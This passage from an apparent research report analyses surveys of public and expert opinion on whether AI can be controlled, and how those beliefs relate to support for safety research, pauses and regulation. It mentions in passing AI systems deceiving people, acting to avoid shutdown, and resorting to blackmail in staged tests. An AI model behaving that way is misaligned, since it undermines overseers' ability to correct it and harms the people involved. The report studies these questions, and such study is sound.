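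The two groups also responded to different statements. The experts' statement was about an off switch, which is only one way to control an AI system. An engineer might distrust the switch but rely on denying the system access to anything important, or trust the switch but fear that the damage would be done before anyone used it. Because the experts' statement included the words "always just", people could reject it if they thought of a single exception, whereas the public's statement was a forecast about humanity in general. The response scales differed too. Pauketat's team counted "somewhat agree" as agreement, but Field's five-point scale had no such option, and an expert who leaned slightly towards yes may have chosen the neutral midpoint. Differences like these could plausibly produce a 16-point gap between two groups with identical beliefs.

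### Which AI and which experts

Two American polls from 2025 illustrate how much answers depend on what people picture when they read "AI". In an Ipsos poll, 42% thought that products and services using AI had more benefits than drawbacks, and 41% thought the reverse. In a Pew poll, 50% were concerned about AI and 10% were excited. In the newsletter article *What Do People Really Think About AI?*, Second Raven tried to find out why the results differed. It put the Ipsos question to 500 American adults in October 2025, then had an AI interviewer ask what they had been thinking of.

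Most respondents had thought of tools like ChatGPT, but others had pictured search algorithms, fitness trackers or something futuristic. Their answers depended more on whose benefits and drawbacks they had considered. Among people who thought only about effects on individuals, 62% saw more benefits than drawbacks and 10% disagreed. Among the 36% who also considered effects on society, 31% saw more benefits and 39% disagreed.

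Second Raven goes too far in concluding that this explains the conflict between the two polls. It never repeated the Pew question, and its version of the Ipsos question produced only half as much disagreement as the original (20% against 41%), so something other than people's interpretation of "AI" must have differed. Some respondents may also have found reasons to fit their answers, since someone who already dislikes AI has good reason to mention unemployment when asked. Still, the difference between the two groups is large. Second Raven suggests that experts and the public may answer so differently about jobs because they have different effects in mind, and Pew's figures can't rule that out.

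Questions about control are even less specific. Pauketat and colleagues told their respondents that "robots/AIs" covered robots, computer programs and virtual copies of human brains, whether they exist now or only in the future, but didn't say what made an AI system "powerful". According to *AI Policy Insights from the AIMS Survey*, 24% of the respondents thought in 2023 that superintelligence already existed. Those among them who agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI may have been thinking of something like ChatGPT, which hardly any safety researcher would have called uncontrollable. Experts misunderstand one another in the same way. When Field asked them for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one complained that people think the warnings are only about language models.

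Pew didn't weight its expert answers because "there's no definitive source of who is an AI expert", as Pasquini told Communications of the ACM. The results therefore depend directly on the mix of experts surveyed. In that survey, 63% of male experts but only 36% of female experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country. The overall figure of 56% implies that about three-quarters of the answers came from men. A sample with equal numbers of men and women would have given about 50%. McClain and colleagues also found differences by employer: 60% of university experts had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly, almost the same as the public's 59%, compared with only 39% of experts at private companies.

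Results can also vary by profession. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* describes its respondents as "very confident" that AI will operate outside human control within ten years. This sounds more pessimistic than any public poll, but only "a sizable minority" feared that AI would escape human control with very harmful results. Many of the 111 may therefore have been thinking of systems that work unsupervised rather than systems that nobody can stop.

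Experts also decide whether to take part. If many sceptics decline because of the questions, as Thomas Dietterich told Scientific American he had done, expert surveys will make the field look more worried than it is. If half of the 979 people who didn't reply to Field would have agreed with the off-switch statement, the true share would be about 48% and most of the 16-point gap would disappear, but nobody knows how they would have answered. The opposite bias is also possible, since Brauner and colleagues recruited partly through their own academic contacts, who may have favoured the technology.

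The surveys are also from different years. The public answered the control statement in mid-2023, and Field's experts seem to have answered a year later. All of these comparisons predate the Hugging Face breach in the summer of 2026, and they also predate late 2025, when some safety researchers started to become more optimistic. If that optimism made experts more confident and the breach worried the public more than it worried specialists, a comparison today would be more likely to find the public less confident. That is a guess, since the breach may well have worried specialists too.

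### Knowledge and confidence

If the public is confident only because it knows little about AI, people who know more should be less confident. The best evidence on this is Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), a survey of 2,000 American adults published by the Future of Life Institute, which led the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development. The survey scored respondents out of 16 on questions about whether AI could already do things such as translate correctly or run a successful company. It defined superhuman AI as AI that greatly exceeds the best human performance at virtually all mental tasks, and expert-level AI as AI that matches skilled professionals and works on its own.

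| View | Low score (0–7) | Moderate score (8–11) | High score (12–16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI becoming impossible to control is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 52% | 66% | 77% |
| Possible human extinction is a good reason not to develop superhuman AI | 48% | 65% | 79% |
| Advanced AI is very likely to do significant harm without proper safeguards | 30% | 52% | 67% |
| Curing diseases is a good reason to develop expert-level AI | 68% | 83% | 91% |

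High scorers were clearly more concerned about losing control, but there are reasons not to read too much into this:

- The score partly measures the belief it is supposed to predict. Respondents earned points for knowing that AI can already deceive people and take actions to avoid being shut down. Fewer than half got each of these right, and anyone who did had an obvious reason to worry about control.
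- Low scorers were less likely to call most things a good reason, whether for or against development. The difference between high and low scorers was 25 points on control and 23 points on curing diseases, although it was smaller for the other benefits and close to zero for a few of them. Some of the low scorers' apparent calm is probably just uncertainty.
- High scorers were also older and better educated than the rest, so knowledge of AI may not be what made them worry.

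The question about control doesn't show whether people think control is possible, either. Someone could call the risk of losing control an excellent reason not to build AI and still be fairly sure that engineers will prevent that loss.

Bryson Gillette reports, however, that frequent users, technology workers and people who rated their own knowledge as advanced or expert held views similar to those of low scorers. Among people who said they worked in AI or machine learning, 52% supported unrestricted development, compared with 46% of those with self-rated advanced or expert knowledge and 39% of low scorers. Some self-rated experts presumably overestimated their knowledge. Others may know from daily work how useful AI is without having read about how it fails, which could also be true of many experts in Pew's survey.

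Other studies have had mixed results on whether people who know more about AI trust it more. Brauner and colleagues cite one in which people who knew more about ChatGPT thought AI was riskier, and others in which technical competence and familiarity were associated with greater trust. Roshni Modhvadia of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, told Communications of the ACM that AI researchers tend to attribute public distrust to low AI literacy. In the United States, at least, the people who scored highest on knowledge of what AI can do were the most worried, which is evidence against that assumption.

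The same pattern seemed to hold among Field's experts, where those familiar with scalable oversight were less likely to trust the off switch (15% against 41%). But fewer than a quarter of the sample knew the term well, so the 15% is only about four of roughly 25 people. That group probably included most or all of the seven safety researchers, none of whom can have agreed if their average was 1.29. Without them, the figure would be about four out of 18, or 22%, and the remaining difference could be chance. The gap may largely reflect differences between professions rather than an effect of knowledge.

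The experts who worried most knew slightly less about the engineering side of machine learning. Field attributes this to their interest in future systems rather than existing ones. A sceptical engineer could use the same data to argue that reading about hypothetical machines makes people less confident that AI can be controlled, and that building real ones restores their confidence.

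## How beliefs about difficulty bear on support for research and regulation

Even if we knew whether the public or experts are more confident that AI safety can be solved, the consequences for policy wouldn't be obvious. People have little reason to pay for research on a problem they think is solved or hopeless. Support for regulation follows a different pattern, and some rules make sense however hard one thinks the problem is.

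### An illustration in numbers

The figures in this model are made up. Suppose a government expects companies to build a very powerful AI system. It can fund extra safety research beforehand or ban the system. The table shows how three people might estimate the chance that the system can be reliably controlled.

| Belief about the problem | Chance of control without extra research | Chance with extra research | Gain from research | Chance of failure that a ban avoids |
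|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solved | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0 | 0.01 |
| Hard | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.50 |
| Nearly hopeless | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.98 |

The gain from research measures perceived tractability. If a failure would do damage L, research is worth that gain times L, minus its cost. A ban is worth the figure in the last column times L, minus the benefits the system would have brought. Support for research should therefore be highest among people who think the problem is hard but not hopeless, while support for a ban should keep rising the harder people think the problem is.

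Bad news about alignment should raise support for research among people who thought the problem was solved and lower it among people who already thought it was hard. A campaigner for research funding and a campaigner for a ban could therefore spread the same bad news for a while, but the research campaigner would want to stop once their audience thought the problem was hard, because more bad news would then lower support for research.

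The nearly hopeless case is less clear than the table suggests, because L may be enormous. If a failure would kill eight billion people, raising the chance of control from 0.02 to 0.03 saves 80 million lives on average, which would justify almost any research budget. But few poll respondents are likely to do this calculation, and most would probably consider one extra chance in a hundred a waste of money.

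Research and a permanent ban are substitutes, because a ban on building a system removes the need to know how to control it. But suppose a temporary pause leaves time for a second round of research, and each round removes the same fraction of the remaining chance of failure. For the person who thinks the problem is hard, the first round cuts that chance from 0.50 to 0.30, and the second cuts it to 0.18. The pause therefore raises the chance of control by 12 points, but without any research it would not raise it at all. Research and a pause are complements in this case, because each is worth more when the other is in place. Someone who thinks the problem is nearly hopeless gets only about one more point from the second round, so support for a pause should also peak among people whose views of the difficulty fall between the extremes, unless people value the delay for its own sake.

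Regulation can also make companies pay for the research. Consider a rule that nobody may release the system until its developer has raised the chance of control to 0.99:

- If the problem is solved, the rule is a formality.
- If it is hard, the developer needs eight rounds of research (0.50 × 0.6⁸ is just under 0.01).
- If it is nearly hopeless, the developer needs about 450 rounds. At one round a year this is a ban in all but name.

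The three people could all vote for this rule while disagreeing completely about what would happen next. This makes it hard to infer beliefs from polls, because many pollsters ask about rules of this kind.

A rule has no value if nobody enforces it, so people who expect regulation to be ineffective should support it less, however difficult they think the problem is. The usual statistics can also fail to show a peak at medium difficulty. With equal numbers of the three people, scoring difficulty as 1, 2 and 3 gives a correlation of only 0.04 between difficulty and the gain from research, which an analyst would report as no relationship.

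### Rules that suit every belief

In September 2026 the Quinnipiac University Poll found that 86% of Americans supported making AI companies meet independent safety standards even if this slowed development, while 9% opposed it. This question is better than most because it mentions a tradeoff. Respondents also chose among four statements about the pace of development, and 47% wanted companies to slow down, while 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone can evaluate their safety. Two weeks earlier, CBS News had reported a similar preference for slowing AI but not stopping it.

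The 30% aren't necessarily more pessimistic about control than the 47%. Evaluating a system is easier than making it controllable, so someone who expects evaluators to be ready next year may be asking for only a short delay.

The Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) summarises the Bryson Gillette survey, in which 64% thought superhuman AI should wait until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never exist. For expert-level AI, the summary reports these two positions separately, with 40% wanting to wait for proof and 17% wanting nobody to build it. That split comes closer than most poll results to distinguishing people who think the problem is hard from people who think it is hopeless. However, the 17% must include some who think control is feasible but don't want to lose their jobs to AI.

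Support for a ban also depends heavily on the alternative. *The AI Safety Majority* (2026) reports a June survey of 1,007 likely voters by the AI Policy Institute, an American think tank that advocates oversight of AI. When the choice was between banning systems more powerful than today's and having no regulation, 63% chose the ban and 17% chose no regulation. When the alternative to a ban was mandatory safety standards, 21% chose the ban and 66% chose the standards. Respondents' beliefs about the difficulty of alignment had not changed between the two questions. The think tank interprets the 63% more as opposition to leaving AI unregulated than as support for prohibition.

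In the same survey, 82% agreed that companies should not build AI smarter than humans until they can demonstrate control. This is close to the ban that 21% chose, which the institute describes as lasting until research proves such systems safe. The gap need not be an inconsistency, because the ban covers AI "more powerful than today's", a lower threshold than "smarter than humans", and because agreeing with a statement is easier than choosing one option over others.

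The table sets some of these answers beside the three people in the model.

| Poll | Policy | Support | Who in the model should favour it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quinnipiac University Poll, 2026 | Independent safety standards, even if development slows | 86% | Anyone |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | No smarter-than-human AI until companies demonstrate control | 82% | Anyone |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | A six-month pause on AI development | 69% | Mainly people who think the problem is hard |
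| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | An immediate pause on advanced AI until it is proven safe | 64% | People who think it is hard or nearly hopeless |
| Sentience Institute, 2023 | A ban on general AI that is smarter than humans | 63% | Mainly people who think it is nearly hopeless |
| AI Policy Institute, 2026 | A ban on more powerful AI, chosen over mandatory standards | 21% | Mainly people who think it is nearly hopeless |

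In the 2023 survey, a six-month pause and an outright ban got almost equal support, as did a global ban on data centres large enough to train smarter-than-human AI (64%). If beliefs about difficulty were driving these answers, the pause and the outright ban should have attracted rather different people. In the same survey, 57% of people with an opinion agreed that humanity will be able to control powerful AI. Ignoring small differences in who answered each question, at least a fifth must have thought both that humans will be able to control such AI and that governments should ban it (57 + 63 − 100 = 20).

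Some of that fifth probably agreed out of habit. The rest aren't necessarily confused, because someone who sees a 90% chance that people will control AI may still find a 10% chance of catastrophe unacceptable.

Most of these questions let people support safety without giving anything up. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) made people weigh safety against other things through a conjoint experiment, in which respondents compare pairs of invented proposals whose features vary at random. They surveyed 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, Britain and the United States in December 2025. Each proposal put either safety or innovation first, relied on either government regulation or company self-regulation, and worked either nationally or internationally.

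Respondents chose safety-first proposals 12 percentage points more often than innovation-first ones, or roughly 56% to 44%. The effect was about four times as large as the effects of the other two features. It was among the strongest in the United States and too small to distinguish from chance in China. That split is much narrower than 86–9. The comparison is slightly unfair, since even the innovation-first proposals were some kind of regulation and people rated them favourably on average. But it suggests that much of the near-unanimity in American polls comes from not offering respondents a serious alternative.

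### Technology experts who wanted more of both

The model implies that people who think AI is already safe should want less research and less regulation. Two surveys reported by MITRE (2023), an American nonprofit that does research for the federal government, give some reason to doubt this. The Harris Poll surveyed 2,050 adults for MITRE in early November 2022, a few weeks before ChatGPT appeared. The other survey covered 200 people who work in technology and follow it closely.

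| Statement | Public agreeing | Technology experts agreeing |
|---|---|---|
| Today's AI technologies are safe and secure | 48% | 66% |
| AI should be regulated to ensure adequate consumer protection | 82% | 91% |
| Industry should invest more in AI assurance measures to protect the public | 70% | 92% |

("Assurance" means checking that an AI system does what it is supposed to do. MITRE develops assurance tools, so it has an interest in the third answer.)

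The experts were more confident than the public in existing AI, but also more in favour of both regulation and investment. At least 57% of them must have thought both that AI was safe and that it needed regulating. Perhaps they were distinguishing between the AI of 2022 and later systems. Or they may have known what assurance involves and thought it worked. In that case, their stronger support for investment fits the model fairly well, because it came from seeing the problem as more tractable rather than from greater fear.

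Public support was 12 points higher for regulation than for investment, while the experts supported the two almost equally. Respondents didn't have to choose between them, and neither statement included a price. The experts also aren't AI researchers as this report defines them, since a network administrator who reads technology magazines and belongs to a professional association might have qualified.

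According to MITRE, public support for more industry investment in assurance rose to 81% in a 2023 follow-up survey, and 85% backed a nationwide effort by government, industry and academia to make AI safe and secure. By then millions of people had tried a chatbot. The increase could mean that respondents saw the problem as more serious, saw it as more fixable, or had simply heard of it.

### Paying for research or passing rules

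No published poll seems to make people choose between funding safety research and restricting AI. Nor does any seem to compare support for either policy with beliefs about whether further research would make AI easier to control. The model's central prediction, that support for research is highest among people who think the problem is moderately difficult, is therefore untested.

A 2024 poll in the AI Policy Institute's *Voters Prefer AI Regulation that Mandates Safety Measures Over Industry Self-Regulation* comes closest to forcing a choice between research and regulation. Respondents ranked priorities from a US Senate plan for AI. Monitoring to keep AI from adversaries came first with 67%, followed by required safety testing with 63%. Federal funding for AI research got 30%, but its purpose was "to keep the US ahead on AI". Someone who thought alignment was hard and wanted public money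 spent on it might well have ranked that item last. The percentages also add up to far more than 100, so ranking testing highly didn't mean rejecting research.

Polls about research funding in general have the same weakness. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. Of these, 61% supported research involving AI, 52% supported industry funding for it, and 46.5% supported federal funding, which 32% opposed. The question didn't specify an amount or distinguish work on controlling AI from work on making it more powerful. Nearly 70% of the same respondents thought that using AI in science and technology would have unintended harmful outcomes, which could be a reason to oppose work on making AI more powerful and to fund work on controlling it.

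In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 70% of AI researchers wanted society to give AI safety research, broadly defined, higher priority. Most called alignment harder than other AI problems, but few seemed to find it more valuable to work on. These answers seem to reflect a belief that alignment is very difficult and only ordinarily tractable, which under the model would lead to moderate support for alignment research.

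Attendees of the February 2026 summit on existential risk put advocacy and policy ahead of technical safety research, which is close to the choice missing from public polls. They may still believe that research works. The gain in the model is the gain from extra research, which may be small if the best projects already have funding or if companies wouldn't use the results unless required to.

### What distrust of AI scientists means for funding

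People's willingness to fund research may depend less on how hard they think the problem is than on what they think of the people who would get the money. In *Public perceptions of AI science and scientists relatively more negative* (PNAS Nexus, 2025), Walter, Ophir and colleagues asked national samples of American adults to rate AI scientists on 13 items, each with a top score of 5, in February 2024 and again a year later. They compared the results with ratings of scientists in general and of climate scientists.

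AI scientists scored lowest on unintended consequences, averaging 2.33 in 2025 against 2.85 for scientists in general. Their competence score was 3.65, not far below the 3.91 of other scientists. Americans seem to regard people who work on AI as able but careless, so those who doubt that AI will be controlled may still think AI scientists could make it safe if they took the trouble.

Walter and colleagues then tested which opinions were associated with support for federal funding of AI research. Prudence, the factor that includes the item on unintended consequences, had a small effect. Its standardised coefficient in 2025 was 0.12, compared with 0.16 for credibility and 0.31 for the perceived benefits of AI research. Political ideology made no detectable difference, although it clearly did for climate science and science in general. Together, the factors explained about 20% of the variation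 in support, down from 31% the year before.

If AI scientists trailed other scientists by 0.52 points on every part of prudence, as they do on unintended consequences, the unstandardised coefficient of 0.20 implies that support for funding would be only about a tenth of a point lower on the funding scale. The same shortfall in perceived benefit would reduce support by about twice as much (0.52 × 0.39 ≈ 0.2). An advocate who wanted a bigger public budget for AI research would therefore do better to emphasise the research's benefits than to promise that researchers are careful.

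For safety research, the effect of perceived prudence might even reverse. Someone who thinks AI scientists carelessly cause harm has reason to oppose funding them to build larger models, but an equally good reason to pay others to inspect those models. Walter's team asked about AI research as a whole, so the answers don't separate these two reactions.

Other polls suggest that people care who does the inspecting. In the Bryson Gillette survey, people wanted international scientific organisations and national regulators to decide how advanced AI develops, and technology companies came only fourth in the full report from the Future of Life Institute (2025). When asked whom they would trust for guidance on AI safety, 69% chose sources that included AI researchers at universities and nonprofits. Gallup found that 72% of Americans wanted independent experts to test AI systems before release. The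 public could therefore resist a government programme that paid AI companies to study their own products but accept a university programme on the same subject, even if people thought the problem equally hard.

### Whether the belief causes the preference

Someone who doubts that AI can be controlled may want it regulated for some other reason. Dislike of AI companies could lead to both the doubt and the support for regulation. So could an existing wish for regulation, if favouring a remedy makes people more willing to believe in the danger. In the reverse case, which psychologists call solution aversion, people play down a problem because they dislike the proposed remedy.

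The 2023 American survey allows a partial test. Bullock and colleagues used its data to predict support for slowing AI down and for banning advanced AI. The coefficients below come from their full model. Each gives the change in support, in standard deviations, for a one-standard-deviation increase in the predictor, holding the other predictors and several demographic factors constant.

| Predictor | Slowing down | Bans |
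|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk from AI | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in the AI industry | −0.14 | 0.05 (could be zero) |
| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |

Perceived risk was by far the strongest predictor, with a correlation of 0.60 with support for slowing down and 0.64 with support for bans. Distrust of companies doesn't explain these correlations, since controlling for trust in the AI industry lowers them only to about 0.52 and 0.61. Controlling for perceived risk, however, reduces the correlation between industry trust and support for bans to almost zero. If distrust of companies were the common cause, that correlation should have persisted, and the correlations with perceived risk should have largely disappeared.

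That is fairly good evidence against one rival explanation, but perceived risk isn't the same as perceived difficulty, since people can expect harm from AI that obeys its owners. The closest existing evidence on how perceived control relates to policy preferences comes from the index of trust in the AI industry, which includes the question about whether an AI's creators can control it. The index had only a weak effect once the model included perceived risk, and nobody can tell from the published coefficients how much of that effect came from beliefs about control.

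The result for trust in government is easier to interpret in terms of efficacy than trust. Two of the measure's three questions asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, so the positive coefficients partly mean that people favour restrictions more when they think restrictions can work. The relationship appears only after adjustment; the unadjusted correlation with support for slowing down was −0.05. People who trust government also tend to trust AI and the companies that make it, and these attitudes are associated with less support for slowing down.

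Habitual agreement is harder to correct for. All four statements about risk described AI as harmful, and five of the six policy statements favoured restriction, so people who agree out of habit would score high on both, and adjusting for trust would not remove this effect.

Lundgren and Tallberg also found that people who saw more risk were more supportive of regulation, but trust in technology firms made no detectable difference in their data. The contrast with the American results may arise because Lundgren and Tallberg asked whether AI "requires regulation", which somebody who trusts OpenAI or Google could easily accept while objecting to a slowdown. Trust in government and left-right ideology had no clear effect either, but people who knew more about AI were more supportive.

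Lundgren and Tallberg's most relevant result is that respondents who thought AI's consequences for society were hard to predict preferred safety-first proposals more strongly than others did. This isn't quite a belief about technical difficulty, since someone could predict how an AI system will behave without knowing how it will affect the labour market. The experiment also doesn't show that this belief causes the preference, because it randomly assigned the features of each proposal but couldn't randomly assign people's beliefs.

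Party politics seems less likely to be a common cause. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 76% of Democrats but only 54% of Republicans held that view in the AP-NORC poll that September, yet similar shares of both parties wanted the government to prioritise keeping AI under human control. In the AI Policy Institute's June poll, 84% of Democrats and 83% of Republicans favoured waiting until companies can demonstrate control. If party loyalty produced both beliefs about control and policy preferences, these questions should have divided the parties about as much as the question about pace did. A general dislike of AI, which exists in both parties, could still be a common cause.

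### The choices before governments in late 2026

According to the AI Policy Institute, the U.S. Congress is debating whether review of the most capable AI models before release should be voluntary or required, and whether states should keep their authority over AI while federal rules take shape. Voters in the institute's June survey preferred required review by 65% to 22%. On state authority, 50% would let states regulate AI until Congress acts, 20% would let them do so indefinitely, and 16% would stop them.

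Required review could take any of the three forms in the model. If reviewers ask only for a report, it is a formality. If they can withhold approval until a developer shows that it can control its system, review may become a long pause or a ban, depending on how hard the problem turns out to be. Legislators who disagree about the difficulty could therefore vote for the same bill and then argue over it when a developer fails the review.

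The institute compared Democrats and Republicans on 15 measures, none of which was research funding. About two-thirds of each party supported the closest measure, authorising the federal AI testing office. Testing helps safety researchers as well as regulators because it shows which methods work, but it is different from developing better ways to control models.

In Britain, one public body could both conduct AI safety research and regulate AI. The AI Safety Institute, since renamed the AI Security Institute, began as a research and testing organisation without regulatory powers. In the January 2025 YouGov survey for ControlAI, 74% of British adults supported making it a regulator and 82% supported mandatory testing of advanced AI by the institute. Regulatory powers could help its research by letting it demand access to models that it would otherwise have to request. However, it could also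 have to judge companies whose cooperation its research depends on.

Most Americans agree that AI needs rules but disagree about who should write them. Gallup found that 97% wanted rules for AI safety and security, but 54% wanted the government to make them and 53% wanted companies to agree on a shared set. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a similar result from a Fox News poll, in which eight in ten voters preferred careful development to rapid development but agreed little on who should regulate it. The AP-NORC poll found that 39% of adults trusted neither party to do a good job on AI, while 23% trusted the Democrats more and 21% the Republicans. Some people who trust neither party may not support a particular bill because they doubt it would work, and no fact about alignment would change that.

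Fortune reports that leaders of the companies building the most advanced models have called for a slowdown so that regulation can catch up, while President Trump has resisted because he fears that China would gain an advantage. His objection matters to whether a pause and research are complements, because a pause in one country gives its safety researchers more time only if developers elsewhere don't use the same months to build the system first. If they do, the danger arrives before the second round of research, and the 12-point gain from the pause in the model disappears.

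A joint pause would avoid this, but the public supports international arrangements less than almost any domestic safeguard. In the AI Policy Institute's survey, 55% supported international coordination and 26% opposed it, while 86% wanted a guaranteed off switch for the most powerful systems. Lundgren and Tallberg found that people in most of the seven countries they surveyed preferred international regulation to national regulation. The two exceptions were the countries whose agreement would matter most. Americans had no clear preference, and Chinese respondents preferred national regulation.

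## Experiments on telling people that AI safety is hard

Lundgren and Tallberg found that people who consider AI unpredictable are more supportive of safety-first rules, but they couldn't tell whether the belief causes the preference. A message experiment can give better evidence of cause because researchers randomly assign what people read. If one group reads that AI is hard to control and another reads a neutral text, any difference in their later answers beyond what chance would produce comes from the reading.

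The wording of the text matters a great deal. "An AI system could kill everyone" is about danger, "nobody knows how to control such a system yet" is about technical difficulty, and "nobody ever will" is about hopelessness. Campaigners often combine these claims in one paragraph, but a sense of danger gives people reason to want both research and restrictions, while hopelessness gives them reason to want only a ban.

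### Experts who read a warning

Field's experts rated nine statements about AI, read a passage that the survey software picked at random, and then rated the statements again. There were four passages:

- an excerpt from Stuart Russell's *Myths and Moonshine* that summarises fears about alignment
- Bill Joy's *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, a well-known warning that is mostly about other technologies
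- part of Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, a vivid scenario of the near future
- a WIRED article about a trick that could block malicious uses of AI, which served as the baseline because it avoids AGI and extinction.

Russell's excerpt comes closest to a message about technical difficulty, while Joy's and Aschenbrenner's mainly convey danger. After the reading, slightly fewer experts thought that people overstate catastrophic risks, and slightly more thought that researchers should be concerned about them. Field couldn't distinguish either change from chance. The experts found Russell's excerpt the most convincing, but it didn't clearly change their minds.

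This null result is weak evidence, because the experiment could have missed a real effect. Only 87 of the 111 experts continued past the passage, or about 22 per text. If individual changes had a standard deviation of 0.8 points, the average changes in two groups of that size would have to differ by about half a point on the five-point scale to be statistically significant. Few people change their views that much after less than five minutes of reading. The 24 who dropped out may also have included those whom the passage annoyed most.

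None of the nine statements was about regulation or funding. The closest was "Safety work often slows important progress and wastes time", but only 17% agreed with it beforehand, so there was little room for a warning to lower that figure.

Field also published four of the readers' objections, two of which were to forecasts of AI progress. One expert complained that the passage extrapolated "naively from a graph". In none of the four does a reader dispute that alignment is hard. Four hand-picked comments are weak evidence, but they fit the earlier finding that experts' worry depends on whether they expect AGI.

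### Learning that nobody understands language models

*Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an experiment on telling the public that AI safety is hard, although it studied whether people see AI differently when writers describe it in human terms, as in "the model thinks". Between January and May 2026, the researchers recruited Americans with no computing background through Prolific, a platform that pays people to take part in studies. Each person read seven or eight pages of excerpts from published articles. The researchers then kept the 815 people who correctly answered at least seven of nine questions about the excerpts.

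The subject of the articles made a difference, while human-like wording made almost none. Some participants read a packet about large language models, including a magazine feature which reports that nobody fully understands how these models work and calls such understanding "a crucial step towards controlling future models". The feature treats this as a scientific puzzle, so its message is that the problem is technically difficult but not hopeless. Others read about the recommendation systems behind services such as Netflix. A smaller group read a packet of warnings: an overview of catastrophic AI risks, a report on the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's account of models that resorted to blackmail in staged tests.

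Hou and colleagues published averages that allow a comparison of these topics, although they didn't set out to make one. Most questions changed between the first questionnaire and the second. The later statements about losing control were stronger, so agreement fell in every group, even among people who had just read about blackmail. The table therefore shows each group's change relative to that of the people who read about recommendation systems, in points on a five-point scale.

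| Outcome | Read that nobody fully understands language models | Read the packet of warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement that humans may lose control | +0.37 | +0.58 |
| Confidence in AI safety testing | +0.08 | −0.46 |
| Favourable view of AI's effect on society | +0.05 | −0.48 |

Judging by the published p-values, the margin of error is around 0.1 in the first column and 0.2 in the second. So the two small numbers could easily be due to chance, and the other four almost certainly aren't.

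The language-model packet had more than half the effect of the warnings on people's views about loss of control. But it barely changed their confidence in testing or their general view of AI, whereas the warnings damaged both. If this holds up, it suggests that it's possible to tell the public that engineers don't understand their models without making people think nothing can be done.

There are several reasons to be cautious about the 0.37-point effect. One of the three later statements about control was that AI systems "may increasingly act in ways that are not fully understood by anyone", which is close to what participants had just read in the magazine feature. Answers to that statement would have had to move by 1.1 points to produce the whole effect alone. That is a lot, so answers to the other two probably moved as well, but the averages don't separate them. The packet also contained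 OpenAI's announcement of a model that it compared to PhD students, so readers learned how capable AI is becoming as well as how poorly it is understood. People who had spent half an hour on film recommendations may also have had a less threatening kind of AI in mind when they answered.

The comprehension test also removed about 16% of those who read about language models but 5% of those who read about recommendation systems. This probably didn't cause the difference, since the groups that remained had almost identical views on control before they read anything.

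The fall in confidence in testing matters because much proposed regulation relies on tests. People who lose confidence in tests might want stricter ones, or might want a ban because no test seems good enough. Hou and colleagues didn't ask about policy, but they cite earlier work by Palm, Kingsland and Bolsen, who found that framing affects Americans' support for developing AI, which is closer to a policy question.

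### Arguments, counterarguments and music

AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes a series of deliberately informal polls of Americans. About 570 people, 500 of them in the main round, estimated the chance that very advanced AI would drive humanity extinct or substantially disempower it. They then read one of eleven short arguments and gave a new estimate.

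Most of the arguments are about danger, but one rests on the premise, in AI Impacts' words, that humans "won't figure out" how to give AI systems goals compatible with human welfare. This is an unqualified prediction of failure, and no other message in these experiments comes closer to telling people that the problem is hopeless.

In the main round of 500 people, 65% didn't change their estimate, 20% raised it and 15% lowered it. The average rose by about 1.3 percentage points. A gap at least this large between the shares who raised and lowered their estimates would occur by chance about 6% of the time, so the arguments may have had no effect.

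The pollsters also included a dummy argument, which began like the others but said only that AI might contribute a lot to making music. People rated it the third most compelling argument, but it ranked third from the bottom for raising their estimates. This is evidence against relying on people's own reports of what persuades them.

An argument about "black boxes", the closest to the claim that nobody understands AI, did about as badly as the dummy argument. Arguments about ordinary human processes getting out of hand did best, ahead of those about dangerous new agents. But with only about 45 people per argument, the ranking is mostly noise. The argument from expert opinion did worst, possibly because it gave 5% as an example of the risk that experts see. A commenter suggested that people moved towards this number, and since the median starting estimate was 11%, many would have had to lower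 theirs.

The first, small round unintentionally tested the effect of counterarguments, because each argument came with a list of them. Of 40 people, 21 lowered their estimates, often while calling the argument fairly compelling, and only 7 raised them. When AI Impacts dropped the counterarguments, estimates went up overall. It did so in a later round instead of randomly assigning people within the same round, so something else may have differed too. Still, most message experiments leave out counterarguments, although a newspaper warning about AI usually comes with a reply.

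### Articles and videos about extinction

The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns to reduce threats to humanity's survival, reported a much larger shift. It divided 500 American and Dutch adults from Prolific into ten groups of 50 and showed each group an article or video about the danger of AI. Participants' average estimate of the chance that AI will cause human extinction within a century rose from 13.5% to 20.3%. Videos raised estimates by nearly five points more than articles did. Depending on the article or video, 26% to 64% of participants added AI to their list of possible causes of extinction or ranked it higher.

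The study had no control group. Participants were asked how likely AI is to kill everyone before and after watching a film about that outcome, so they could guess which answer the researchers hoped for. Responses to the dummy argument about music also show that some people change their answers whatever they read. But 6.8 points is about five times the average shift that AI Impacts found, and a good video may well persuade more people than a list of premises.

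The Observatory also reports widespread support for government regulation among people whose awareness rose. This is weak evidence that the videos had an effect, since regulation is also popular with people who haven't seen them. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, so the added worry did not increase support for every kind of government action.

### Competing worries and willingness to act

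*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments on whether talk of extinction makes people forget the harm AI is already doing, as some critics claim. The 10,800 participants saw headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, its immediate effects on society or its benefits. Participants were much more concerned about immediate harms than about extinction, and headlines about catastrophe did not lower their concern about immediate harms. A sample this large would very likely have revealed a large distraction effect.

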